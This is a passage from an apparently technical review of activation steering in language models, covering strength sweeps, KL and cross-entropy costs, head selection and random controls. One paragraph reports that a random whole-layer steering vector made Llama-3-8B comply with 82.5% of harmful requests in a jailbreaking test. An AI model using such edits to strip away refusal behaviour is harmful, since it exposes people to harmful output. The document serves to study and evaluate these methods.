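where $\pi_j$ is how often context $c_j$ occurs, and the variance is over tokens $Z$ drawn from the unedited model's predictions for that context. The last term stands for everything that shrinks faster than α² near zero.

There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its data, so a small edit in any direction hardly raises it. The variance appears because only differences in $M$ matter. An edit that raised every token's score equally would change nothing after rescaling.

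In the four-token example, the variance is 0.81, so the predicted increase for that context is about 0.41α². At α = 0.2, the formula gives 0.016 and the true value is 0.018. At α = 1.6, it gives 1.04, but the true value is 1.69.

Other work finds the same kind of cost in full-size transformers. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a vector just before the final matrix that produces the logits. They show that the KL divergence is, to leading order, half the variance of the resulting shift in the logits. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the result to vectors added in earlier layers:

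$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top G\, \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the added vector and $G$ is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the cost, but two vectors of the same length can have very different costs. Wang and colleagues used $G$ to find cheaper directions for changing verb forms, such as "run" to "runs". They then compared methods at the same amount of intended change. A direction computed in the style of ITI disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens more than theirs did, by a median factor of 2.0 on GPT-2 Small, 3.1 on Llama-3-8B and 3.6 on Qwen3-8B. A better direction can therefore reduce the damage without a reduction in the gain.

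KL divergence is a safer measure than cross-entropy for estimating how fast the damage grows, because it follows the square law under weaker assumptions. It is zero at α = 0 and can't be negative, so it has no linear term whether or not the model fits the data. Cross-entropy can have a linear term if the fit is imperfect, as it is for Alpaca and Vicuna on web text, so a small edit could in principle lower their cross-entropy.

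### Very strong edits and the prompt

In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps rising as α increases and approaches a straight line. In a real transformer it levels off, because the model normalises the residual stream to a standard size before each attention block, each MLP and the final output matrix.

Normalisation limits how much each later layer can add, however large the edit is. As α grows, the term αv outweighs both the original residual stream and everything the later layers contribute. The final normalisation then removes its length and leaves only its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach

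$$\mathrm{LN}(\pm v)\, W^\top$$

where LN is the normalisation and the sign is that of α. The prompt does not appear in this expression. At extreme strengths the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user has written, and its cross-entropy settles at whatever that fixed set of probabilities scores on ordinary text.

The same argument applies to constant offsets added to attention heads if $v$ is replaced by the sum of the combined offsets from all edited layers, provided that sum is not zero. If a sweep covers only high strengths, a flat cross-entropy curve may mean that the model has already stopped responding to the prompt, not that the edit has stopped causing damage. Finding nearly the same probabilities for two unrelated prompts would confirm that the model no longer responds to the prompt.

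### Why a small edit can be worth its cost

In the four-token example, the target concept's probability initially rises by about 23 percentage points per unit of α, while the cross-entropy curve starts out flat. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already used this contrast to argue that small edits are efficient. They modelled an edit's effect on unrelated questions as random noise in the logits, which is as likely to raise the correct answer's score as to lower it. The linear effects therefore tend to cancel, leaving a loss proportional to the square of the edit's strength.

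If the gain is $g\alpha$ and the cost is $c\alpha^2$, the net benefit is

$$B(\alpha) = g\alpha - c\alpha^2$$

Its slope is $g - 2c\alpha$, which is zero at $\alpha = g/(2c)$, the best strength. The net benefit falls back to zero at $\alpha = g/c$, the break-even point, which is always twice the best strength. Suppose that each unit of strength adds 2 points to a truthfulness score and that $c = 0.1$, with damage in the same points:

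| α | Gain | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 (best) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 (break-even) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 62.5 | −12.5 |

Half the best strength gives three quarters of the maximum net benefit and does a quarter of the damage that the best strength does. Net benefit also changes little near its maximum, so setting α 20% too high or too low loses only 4% of it. Searching for the exact optimum is rarely worthwhile, especially if the test scores are noisy.

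The calculation needs gain and damage in the same units, and no theorem determines how to convert one to the other. Someone has to decide how much extra perplexity, or how many vague answers, to accept for each point of truthfulness gained. Doubling the weight on damage doubles $c$ and halves both the best strength and the break-even point.

The straight line for the gain is also only an approximation. It overstates the gain once the S-curve begins to level off. For a rare behaviour, it understates the gain, which starts slowly and then speeds up, so a test at very low strength can make the edit seem not worth using.

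Theory alone does not provide $g$ and $c$ accurately enough to skip the sweep. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B models towards and away from harmful and racist answers. The curves had the expected shapes, and a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the behaviour with a moderate loss on MMLU. But the best-fitting rate constant was 0.5 to 3 for the behaviour curves and 0.33 to 0.66 for the loss of helpfulness, while direct estimates from the model's activations were 0.1 to 0.4 for both. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) likewise reports that the position and width of the useful range of strengths differ between concepts, and that the range also varies with the prompt, method and model.

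### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models from five families and on a one-layer GPT that they trained themselves:

| Family | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One-layer GPT | 9 million |
| GPT-2 | 0.12, 0.77 and 1.5 billion |
| Gemma 3 | 1 and 4 billion |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion |
| Mistral | 7 billion |

The steering experiments covered 12 concepts: eight moods or traits (apathetic, depression, evil, humorous, impolite, joy, lying and optimistic), three topics (math, coding and medical), and sycophancy. For each vector, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts showing the concept. The 500 contrasting texts either showed its opposite or came from the steered model starting from an empty prompt. The edit added the difference between the two sets' mean activations to the residual stream at one layer.

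They took the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200, on the raw difference-of-means scale, and traced each one's probability back to α = 0. As α increased, most of the probabilities rose and then fell as predicted, but a few kept rising. For edits in the middle and late layers, the eight tokens were mostly words related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Fewer were related to it for edits in early layers.

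This selection favours tokens that a strong edit promotes, so it is a weak test of whether off-target tokens peak earlier. Off-target tokens did show the same rise and fall when the researchers pushed the model in the opposite direction. The tokens that became most likely at high strength generally had the most extreme log-odds only when the edit was in the last layer. For edits in earlier layers, the theory predicts the shape of the curves but not which tokens will become most likely.

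The S-curve prediction had the most exceptions, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as "more often true than false". At each strength, the models wrote 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. Edits in early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the concept of lying gave less clean results than joy. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

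Some curves rose, dipped and rose again, at least partly because of the judge's scoring. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, moderate edits produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A new prompt with examples of what not to count removed much of this false early rise. The original prompt accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high score on these curves shows that concept words are present, not that the answer is good.

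Cross-entropy matched the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, it followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in all the models and plateaued at high strengths. In a separate test with the evil vector, MMLU scores fell as the strength increased. These comparisons support the shape of the curve but do not test whether the variance formula gives the right rate of increase in a full-size model.

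Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found similar curves on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a different measure. For each question, they took two written answers, one with the target trait and one without, and calculated the probability that the model would produce each. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities rose almost in a straight line at low strengths, then bent and flattened. The combined probability of the two answers, their measure of general usefulness, was highest near zero strength, fell as the edit got stronger in either direction, and eventually levelled off. The formulas they fitted to these curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. But the formulas have several adjustable parameters for each direction of the edit, so a close fit is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

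### Where the predictions apply

The theorems of Taimeskhanov and colleagues cover one vector added to one representation that then passes through only a linear map and a softmax. ITI adds offsets to heads in many layers, and later layers process the earlier offsets in ways the simplified model leaves out. For small enough edits, the logits still change roughly in proportion to α, so KL should still grow roughly as α². One can check this by measuring KL at a low strength and at double that strength. If the second value is about four times the first, the square law is a reasonable guide in that range. If the ratio is far from four, the optimum $g/(2c)$ is unreliable. Predicting how the damage changes as heads are added is a separate problem, because it depends on how their offsets combine.

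Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "always hurts" performance, by which they mean cross-entropy on text like the training data. That is compatible with a large gain on a particular task. Suppose the right answers to a set of questions follow some other distribution, $q$. In the simplified model, the slope of the cross-entropy on those answers at α = 0 is

$$\bar{M}_{\text{model}} - \bar{M}_{q}$$

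where the two terms are the average of $M$ under the model's predictions and under $q$. If the right answers contain more high-$M$ tokens than the model would normally write, the slope is negative and a small edit improves the predictions. In the four-token example, if "happy" is always the right word, cross-entropy falls until α reaches about 1.6 and rises after that.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the cross-entropy of steered answers under the unedited model, with a system prompt telling that model to behave in the desired way. For most combinations of method and trait, cross-entropy was lowest near the best non-zero strength, although with one method for honesty it rose at higher strengths.

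The square law also doesn't apply to every individual behaviour. The equation for the target concept holds for any other concept too, and its slope at α = 0 is usually not zero. An edit can therefore change refusals or politeness in proportion to its strength, even while the total KL is still tiny. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a sweep on Llama-3.2-3B, uncorrected steering towards one value affected other values roughly in proportion to its effect on the target. Lowering α hardly improves the ratio of gain to harm for a side effect like that, because both shrink together.

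## Raising the strength

A strength sweep keeps the edited heads and their directions fixed and changes only α. When Li and colleagues swept α for ITI on LLaMA-7B, the true\*informative score rose and then fell. As the model became more truthful, it also answered more questions with "I have no comment". Li and colleagues used 5% of TruthfulQA's questions to compute the directions and another 5% for validation, about 41 questions each, and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

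The score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so it peaks where a small increase in α raises truthfulness by the same proportion as it lowers informativeness. Vicuna with ITI was already truthful on 88.6% of questions, so raising that to 100% would still lower its score if informativeness fell by more than about 11% of its current value.

The direction itself may cause some of the non-answers. "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions, so it can appear among the answers labelled true, and the difference of means then points partly towards it. This side effect would start at low strength and grow along with the gain. Removing those answers and recomputing the directions would work better than lowering α.

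The best α also changed with the data. It was 15 in this sweep but 20 in two-fold cross-validation, which fits the edit on one half of the questions and tests it on the other, then swaps the halves. When ITI used only 5% of the questions, it scored almost the same as with half of them (43.5% versus 42.3%), but its KL divergence was higher (0.40 versus 0.27). The sweep is therefore worth repeating when the directions change, even if the heads stay the same.

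### Damage depends on direction as well as distance

Li and colleagues also searched for the best α separately for each of four kinds of direction. One kind came from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding a direction that separates paired true and false statements without labels showing which is which.

| Direction | Best α | True\*informative | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
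| No edit | – | 30.5% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 2.41 | 0.27 |

A strength that is safe for one direction can be far too high for another, even in the same heads. At 20 standard deviations, the random direction raised perplexity on web text from 8.7 to 8.9, while the difference of means raised it to 11.1 and caused about 13 times as much KL divergence. The CCS direction caused as much KL divergence at α = 5 as the probe weights did at α = 15. If KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, CCS would cause about nine times as much at equal α.

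The edits in these comparisons do not move head outputs quite the same distance, because ITI measures σ along whichever direction it uses, and head outputs vary more along some directions than others. Dutta and colleagues removed this difference by giving a random direction the same length as their own. They edited eight heads of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Accuracy was 40.8% without edits, 45.0% with their direction and 39.7% with the random one. They describe the random edit as actively harmful, but the model solved only five or six fewer problems with it than without edits.

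Random pushes may do little for two reasons. Later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, and random offsets from several heads partly cancel when the layer adds them up. Random pushes can still be unsafe, however. Guardieiro and colleagues included a random direction among their whole-layer edits of Llama-3-8B, which add a vector to the entire residual stream. With the strength tuned for each task, the random direction made the model comply with 82.5% of harmful requests in a jailbreaking test, compared with 0.6% for the unedited model and 66.2% for the best purpose-built direction. A random control can thus look harmless on web text and still break a behaviour such as refusal, so it needs the same behavioural tests as the real edit.

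### Reversing the sign

Including negative values of α in a sweep helps separate the intended effect from general disturbance. At low strengths, KL grows with α², so it is about the same for both signs. If the direction produces the intended effect, one sign should raise the score and the other should lower it, whereas an edit that only disturbs the model should lower the score with either sign.

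Dutta and colleagues reversed the sign while keeping the heads and the size of α fixed:

| Model and test | Unedited | Normal sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 77.6% | 28.0% |

Let $S(\alpha)$ be the score at strength α. Half the difference between the two signs estimates the effect of the direction, and the distance from their average to the unedited score estimates the effect that both signs share:

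$$\text{directional} = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{shared} = \frac{S(\alpha) + S(-\alpha)}{2} - S(0)$$

The directional effect is 18.1 points for Llama and 24.8 for Qwen, and the shared effect is −0.2 for Llama and −1.0 for Qwen. Nearly all of the change depends on the sign of the edit, which is good evidence that the direction matters. It doesn't show that the text stayed intact, because a reversed edit could lower accuracy by causing wrong calculations or unusable answers. The estimates of both effects are also less reliable when scores are near their minimum or maximum.

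*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* tests a range of positive and negative strengths $\alpha$ for CREST, its method for controlling how often a reasoning model stops to check its work or try another approach. For each head, the vector $v$ is its average output at the end of steps containing words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After every reasoning step, CREST subtracts $\alpha v$ from the outputs of the 7% of heads with the best probes. Positive $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour and negative $\alpha$ amplifies it.

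The unedited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 22.83 steps on 100 problems from MATH500. Editing the top 7% of heads made the number of steps change with α as intended, but editing the bottom 7% barely changed it. Editing the bottom heads is as useful a control as using a random direction, because it shows whether the choice of heads matters.

In one worked example, the model solved a problem in 17 steps without the edit, 12 with suppression and 45 with amplification, and all three answers were correct. The step counts show that α controls how long the model reasons, but a sweep of α also needs an accuracy curve to show where shorter reasoning starts to cause wrong answers.

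The final version of CREST has no α. It removes the whole component of a head's output along $v$ and rescales the rest to the original length. This avoids a sweep over α, but users can't choose a weaker edit if, for example, they want only half as much checking.

### Where the gain peaks

Edits to attention give a fuller curve of effect against strength. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each head, they trained one vector to add to the queries and another to add to the keys, so that the head would attend more to the relevant document. They then scaled both vectors by α in the 20 heads (3% of the total) that already attended most to that document.

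| α | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% |
| 0.3 | 67.1% |
| 0.4 | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.1% |
| 1.0 | 45.8% |

Negative values of α lowered accuracy below 59.4%. The difference in accuracy between α = 0.3 and α = 0.4 is far too small to matter on a test set of 1,327 questions, so accuracy is effectively flat between them.

The attention weights help explain the decline. In one of the edited heads, the relevant document received 21% of the attention without the edit, 40% at α = 0.4 and 41% at α = 0.5. The largest share for any irrelevant document was 16%, 21% and 23% at the same settings, so between α = 0.4 and 0.5 it rose faster than the relevant document's share. At α = 1.0 the relevant document's share fell to 34%, about the same as the largest share for an irrelevant document. At moderate strengths, most of the extra attention came from the attention sink. Zhu and colleagues attribute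 the loss of accuracy at higher strengths to the growing attention to irrelevant documents.

These scores can also roughly check the simple model in which the gain grows with α and the damage with α². If the curve peaks at α = 0.35 with a gain of 7.7 points, the model predicts 65.7% at α = 0.5 and 40.5% at α = 1.0. The first prediction is close to the measured 65.1%, but the second is too low, so the model is reasonably accurate near the peak and inaccurate at about three times the best strength.

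The best α for one task may be wrong for another. Zhu and colleagues tested the same vectors on other tasks with long inputs, using α = 0.2 and −0.2 on 10 or 20 heads. They report that at least one of these four edits improved performance in 34 of 48 task categories. This is weak evidence that the edits help, because even if they only added noise, at least one of the four would beat the unedited model by chance in most categories.

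Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, found a wider plateau in a vision-language model. Their method is meant to keep the model from missing objects in an image without making it report objects that aren't there. For each input, the method slightly increases attention to one region of the image, records how each head's output changes, and adds α times that change to the outputs of 25% of the heads. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, accuracy was stable and above the unedited model's for α between 3 and 6. The default, α = 4, raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.8%.

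They describe this range as broad, and a user could set α 50% above the default without losing the benefit. One reason may be that the offset is recomputed for each input, so α multiplies a change that is already small when the extra attention makes little difference. But the sweep used only POPE, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, so it could not detect damage to longer text. Some separate evidence suggests that writing held up at α = 4, where the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image fell from 50.2% to 46.8%, but there is no such evidence for α = 6.

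### Whole-layer steering for comparison

Whole-layer edits scale strength differently from ITI, so these results show how quickly quality can fall but not which α to use on heads.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested whole-layer edits on Llama-3-8B at strengths from 0.1 to 1. Fluency fell sharply as strength increased for both methods they plotted. In a test where the model had to sound sad while defining art, a difference-of-means edit at 0.4 produced a relevant answer about art and suffering, which the judge scored 1 for fluency and 2 for relevance. At 0.6, the model repeated phrases about grief, sorrow and loss in a loop, and both scores were 0.

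Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed sweep in *Steerable by Design* as a baseline for their own model. They steered three models towards 100 concepts, such as terms related to electrical circuits, while the models answered 10 unrelated instructions per concept. Strength is a multiple of the largest activation along the steering direction in the examples used to compute that direction. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each reply 0 to 2 points for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The quality score combines the last two and is zero if either is zero.

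The table shows part of the sweep for difference-of-means directions, with the concept score first and the quality score second.

| Factor | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 / 1.44 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.31 / 1.78 | 0.32 / 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.34 / 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.19 |
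| 6 | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.01 |

On Pythia, doubling the factor from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced quality from 1.01 to 0.25. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen, where quality was still 1.47 at a factor of 1. A factor chosen on one model can therefore sharply reduce quality on another. The table doesn't show that Pythia is inherently more fragile, because, as Castillo and colleagues warn, the same factor doesn't produce an equal edit on different models.

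Raising the strength doesn't make up for a poor direction. With directions from probe weights, Pythia's concept score rose only from 0.26 to 0.38 over the whole sweep, while quality fell from 1.45 to 0.44. At every factor, the probe directions gave a lower concept score than the difference of means did at a factor of 0.2.

### Why the target score can rise after the text collapses

Pythia's concept score kept rising long after the quality of its replies had collapsed. The score reached its highest value, 1.11, at a factor of 6, where the replies averaged 0.03 for fluency and 0.15 for following the instruction. Castillo and colleagues explain that the judge still detected material related to the concept in text that was no longer coherent.

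The scoring rules allow this because the concept score depends only on whether the judge finds the reply to be about the concept, not on its fluency. If the few tokens that a strong edit promotes are related to the concept, a reply that repeats one of them can get full marks. The sad answer about art likewise counts as sad because it loops through talk of grief and sorrow.

If the promoted tokens are punctuation or fragments of words, the concept score eventually falls as well. This may have happened to SmolLM3, whose concept score at a factor of 6 was slightly below its unedited value. A falling concept score is therefore a late and unreliable warning of lost quality. SmolLM3's concept score peaked at a factor of 1.5, by which point quality had already dropped from 1.71 to 0.30.

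A fluency score helps only if the judge recognises broken text. Castillo and colleagues had three people rate 150 replies without knowing the judge's scores. The judge was usually stricter than the people. Of the 88 replies that people rated 2 for fluency, the judge rated 73 as 1. But of the 15 replies that people rated 0, it also rated 10 as 1. A rule that accepts any reply with a fluency score of at least 1 would have accepted those 10.

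Averages can hide the problem too. If five of ten replies score 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, and the other five score the reverse, both averages are 1, which looks acceptable, but none of the replies is useful. Combining the scores for each reply before averaging is safer, for example by setting the concept score to zero whenever fluency or relevance is zero. Castillo and colleagues combine fluency and instruction-following this way, but when they choose a strength for later experiments, they average the concept and fluency scores before combining them.

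### Running and reading a sweep

A sweep should include α = 0 and start low enough that the edit does almost nothing. Dutta and colleagues reran ITI on their own models at strengths from 8 to 32 and reported the best result. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B scored 44.3% with ITI and 81.0% without it. Even the best strength tested was far worse than no edit, so any useful strength must have been below 8, which the sweep did not cover.

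Doubling α at each step covers a wide range with few runs. For an ITI-style edit, a reasonable first pass is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 standard deviations, plus two or three negative values. A second pass can place four or five evenly spaced points between the last strength that clearly works and the first that clearly fails. Castillo and colleagues used the same 12 factors for every model, and 10 of them left Pythia with a quality score of 0.25 or less. A few runs with factors between 0 and 0.4 would have been much more informative.

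Every strength should use the same questions, decoding settings and limit on answer length. One can then count the answers that changed, which is more sensitive than comparing two separate percentages. If an edit corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$ out of $n$, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

If an edit corrects 30 of 300 answers and spoils 15, the gain is 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. The total $b + c$ is also useful, because an edit can have a large effect without changing accuracy, for example by correcting 40 answers and spoiling 40.

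The table lists common patterns and what to try next.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Most answers match the unedited ones word for word, and KL is close to zero | Too little strength | Double α |
| The target behaviour increases, and informativeness, relevance and fluency hold steady | Useful range | Add points on both sides |
| The target score still rises, but more answers are evasive, unusually short or off the topic | Near or past the best strength | Read a sample of answers and try lower values |
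| Answers to unrelated prompts share the same phrases, loop or run to the length limit | Too much strength | Return to the last strength without these signs |
| Side effects grow, but the gain stays near zero at every strength | Unsuitable direction or heads | Change the direction or heads, not α |
| Both signs of α lower the score by similar amounts | Mostly general disturbance | Try lower values, then another direction |

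Evasive answers such as "I have no comment" still read well, so checks for repetition and fluency would miss them. Counting the most common complete answers at each strength can catch them. If the unedited model gives a reply twice in 300 questions and the edited model gives it 40 times, the increase is easy to spot, even if nobody planned to test for that reply.

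## Raising the number of heads

Choosing how many heads to edit requires a second kind of sweep, in which researchers fix α, add heads in ranked order, and run the same tests at each number of heads. Dutta and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B with COMPASS, which uses ITI-style offsets to make a model work through a mathematics problem before answering. They kept the α they had chosen for eight heads, then edited only the top four, two or one.

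| Heads edited | GSM8K accuracy | Average gain per extra head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | – |
| 1 | 75.1% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 81.9% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 83.7% | 0.45 |

One head out of 1,024 provides more than half of the total gain. The last four heads together add 1.8 points, or about 24 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, which is not much more than sampling error.

The sweep stops at eight heads, so it doesn't show where the gain peaks. It may also understate the gain from editing one or two heads. At the same α, editing one head pushes the residual stream much less than editing eight, and a higher α might make up some of the difference. The sweep measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the last four heads caused enough side effects to outweigh their small benefit.

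Some rankings are reliable only within a layer. The attribution score in COMPASS, for example, ignores what later layers do to a head's offset. Dutta and colleagues therefore chose heads from a band of neighbouring layers near the end of the model, where the scores are highest. Ranking heads across the whole model by this score could put them in the wrong order, which would make the curve a poor basis for choosing K.

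The values of K don't need to be evenly spaced, because heads added later usually matter less. In one of their analyses, Stöhr and colleagues tested every number from 1 to 32, then 48, 64, 96, 128 and so on up to the whole model. A first pass that doubles K at each step needs fewer runs.

### Random heads as a control

If the gain rises with K, the number of heads edited, the top-ranked heads may be especially useful, or editing more heads may help regardless of which ones they are. Comparing the results with those from editing random sets of the same size can distinguish between these explanations.

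*Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran this control on models given an image and a text that contradicts it, such as a photo of a person running and a description of the same person standing still. The edit adds a bias to the attention scores of 30 heads, so that they attend more to the image and less to the text, or the reverse. To rank the heads, the researchers copied each head's output from a run with only the image, and separately from a run with only the text, into the run with both. A head's score depends on the smaller of the two copies' effects, averaged over ten examples.

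The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for random and ranked sets of the same size.

| Test | Heads | Random | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues: MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.3 | +4.2 |
| Stöhr and colleagues: spatial questions, Gemma3-4B | 1 | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Same, Ministral3-3B | 7 | −0.4 | +6.5 |
| Same, InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Pan and colleagues: following the image, Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | +0.3 | +32.3 |

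The random heads did almost nothing in any of these tests, so the number of heads alone can't explain the gains.

But the comparison depends on which layers the random heads come from. When Pan and colleagues drew them from the same layers as the ranked heads, accuracy rose by 7.5 points, nearly a quarter of the full gain. Some of the ranking's value therefore seems to come from finding the right layers, and a control drawn from the whole network can't separate that from finding the right heads within them. Dutta and colleagues used the stricter control, drawing their random heads from the same band of layers.

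Pan and colleagues also edited the 30 lowest-ranked heads, and accuracy stayed at 47.2%. This may be a weak control, because their method multiplies each head's bias by its score. The lowest scores may well be zero, in which case the edit does nothing. Consistent with this, accuracy was the same whether they tried to push the model towards the image or towards the text.

Results also vary between random sets of heads, so one set is not enough. Stöhr and colleagues used five and found inconsistent effects across them. For edits that add an offset, comparing the total length of the vectors added to the residual stream is also useful. Heads differ in σ and in how strongly the output matrix passes on their output, so editing a random set at the same α may simply add less to the residual stream.

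### Finding the heads a model depends on

Stöhr and colleagues chose K by removing heads before they steered any. They ranked the heads by activation patching, replaced the outputs of the top k with their average outputs, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right spatial answer survived. Their measure, called faithfulness, is

$$\text{faithfulness}(H) = \frac{F_H - F_\emptyset}{F_{\text{all}} - F_\emptyset}$$

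where $F_H$ is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers when only the heads in set $H$ work normally. $F_{\text{all}}$ is the same difference for the intact model, and $F_\emptyset$ is the difference when every head gives its average output. A value of 1 means that the preference is intact, and 0 means that nothing is left of it.

For each set of questions, they found the smallest k that brought faithfulness below 0.1 and kept it there at every larger k tested. They then took the median across question sets and repeated the procedure with heads in random order.

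| Model | Heads in language part | Removed in ranked order | Removed in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 (0.4%) | 91 (33%) |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 (0.8%) | 208 (25%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 (1.0%) | 576 (50%) |

In the opposite test, keeping only the top k heads and replacing all the others left faithfulness at zero for most values of k. It rose above 0.5 only when about 70% or more of the heads were kept. Although a few heads are necessary for spatial answers, no small set is sufficient, because the computation depends on most of the network.

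The necessity test is more relevant to choosing which heads to edit, because an edit leaves all the other heads running. But editing a head that the model needs may not improve its answers. Stöhr and colleagues checked this by steering smaller and larger sets of heads at the same strength, α = 2.75, and measuring accuracy on spatial questions and on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images.

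With only the top head edited, Ministral gained 4.2 points on spatial questions and lost 0.7 on VQAv2, while InternVL gained 0.1 and lost 0.2. Sets of 23 heads in Ministral and 48 in InternVL, both larger than the chosen sets, brought no further improvement. In Gemma, the largest set raised the gain from about 8 points to 13.3 but also caused the largest loss on VQAv2, 2.5 points.

They had chosen α = 2.75 with 1, 7 and 12 heads edited, which puts the larger sets at a disadvantage. A lower α might have suited 48 heads better. For Gemma, editing more heads clearly produced a larger gain, so choosing one head is a judgement about how much general accuracy to give up.

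Heads in Gemma can also work against each other. On some question sets, removing the top one or two heads reversed the model's answers, and removing four brought faithfulness back to about zero. Stöhr and colleagues attribute this to some lower-ranked heads that oppose the top one and dominate once it is removed. The effect of a group of heads may therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

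### Peaks and plateaus at 20 to 40 heads

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* that the effect of their edit peaked at a moderate number of heads. They showed vision-language models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete "The wolf is howling at the". The models tended to answer "sun", though they would say "moon" without the picture. The edit was meant to restore "moon", the answer based on common knowledge.

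They ranked the heads by how often each one's output favoured the common-knowledge word over the word that matched the picture. Then they edited two groups of heads at the last token of the prompt. They multiplied the attention weights on text by 1 + λ in heads that favoured common knowledge, and the weights on the image by 1 − λ in heads that favoured the picture. At λ = 3 the second factor is −2, so the edit reverses the image's contribution and doubles its size.

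With λ fixed at 3, accuracy peaked with 20 heads from each group, or 40 in total. That is 3.9% of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 5.2% of the 768 in Gemma3-12B. In LLaVA-NeXT, the edit raised the share of examples where "moon" scored higher than "sun" from 27% to 74%. The same edit to 100 random heads made no substantial difference. Ortu and colleagues suggest that editing more than 20 heads per group could make the model unstable, but they didn't measure this.

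The accuracy score compares only two words, so it hides a large side effect. At λ = 3, the common-knowledge word fell from an average rank of 3rd to 31st among all the tokens LLaVA-NeXT could produce next. "Moon" may then rank above "sun" while dozens of other tokens rank above both. The peak at 20 heads therefore shows where the edit best reverses the preference between two words, but fewer heads could work better for getting the model to write the right word.

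Pan and colleagues found that the effect of their edit grew as they edited more heads, then levelled off at around 20 to 30 heads, under 3% of the total. In their main test on Qwen3-VL-8B, editing 30 heads raised agreement with the image from 47.25% to 79.5%, while editing all of the more than 1,000 heads raised it to 77.1%. When they steered towards the text instead, editing 30 heads and editing all of them gave almost identical results (86.75% and 86.70%).

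A stronger edit could hardly have had more effect within the top heads. At α = 30, the edit adds 30 to the top head's attention scores for image tokens and subtracts 30 from its scores for text tokens. This multiplies the ratio of image to text weights by $e^{60}$, so the head puts effectively no weight on text tokens.

The method scales each head's bias by its score, so many of the lower-ranked heads may have received only a small bias. If the test on all heads kept this scaling, the edit was probably concentrated in the top few dozen. In that case, the test shows that adding the remaining heads with scaled biases brings no benefit, but it doesn't show what would happen if every head received the full bias. The answers averaged about three tokens, so the test also can't rule out damage to longer text.

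### Edits to a large share of the heads

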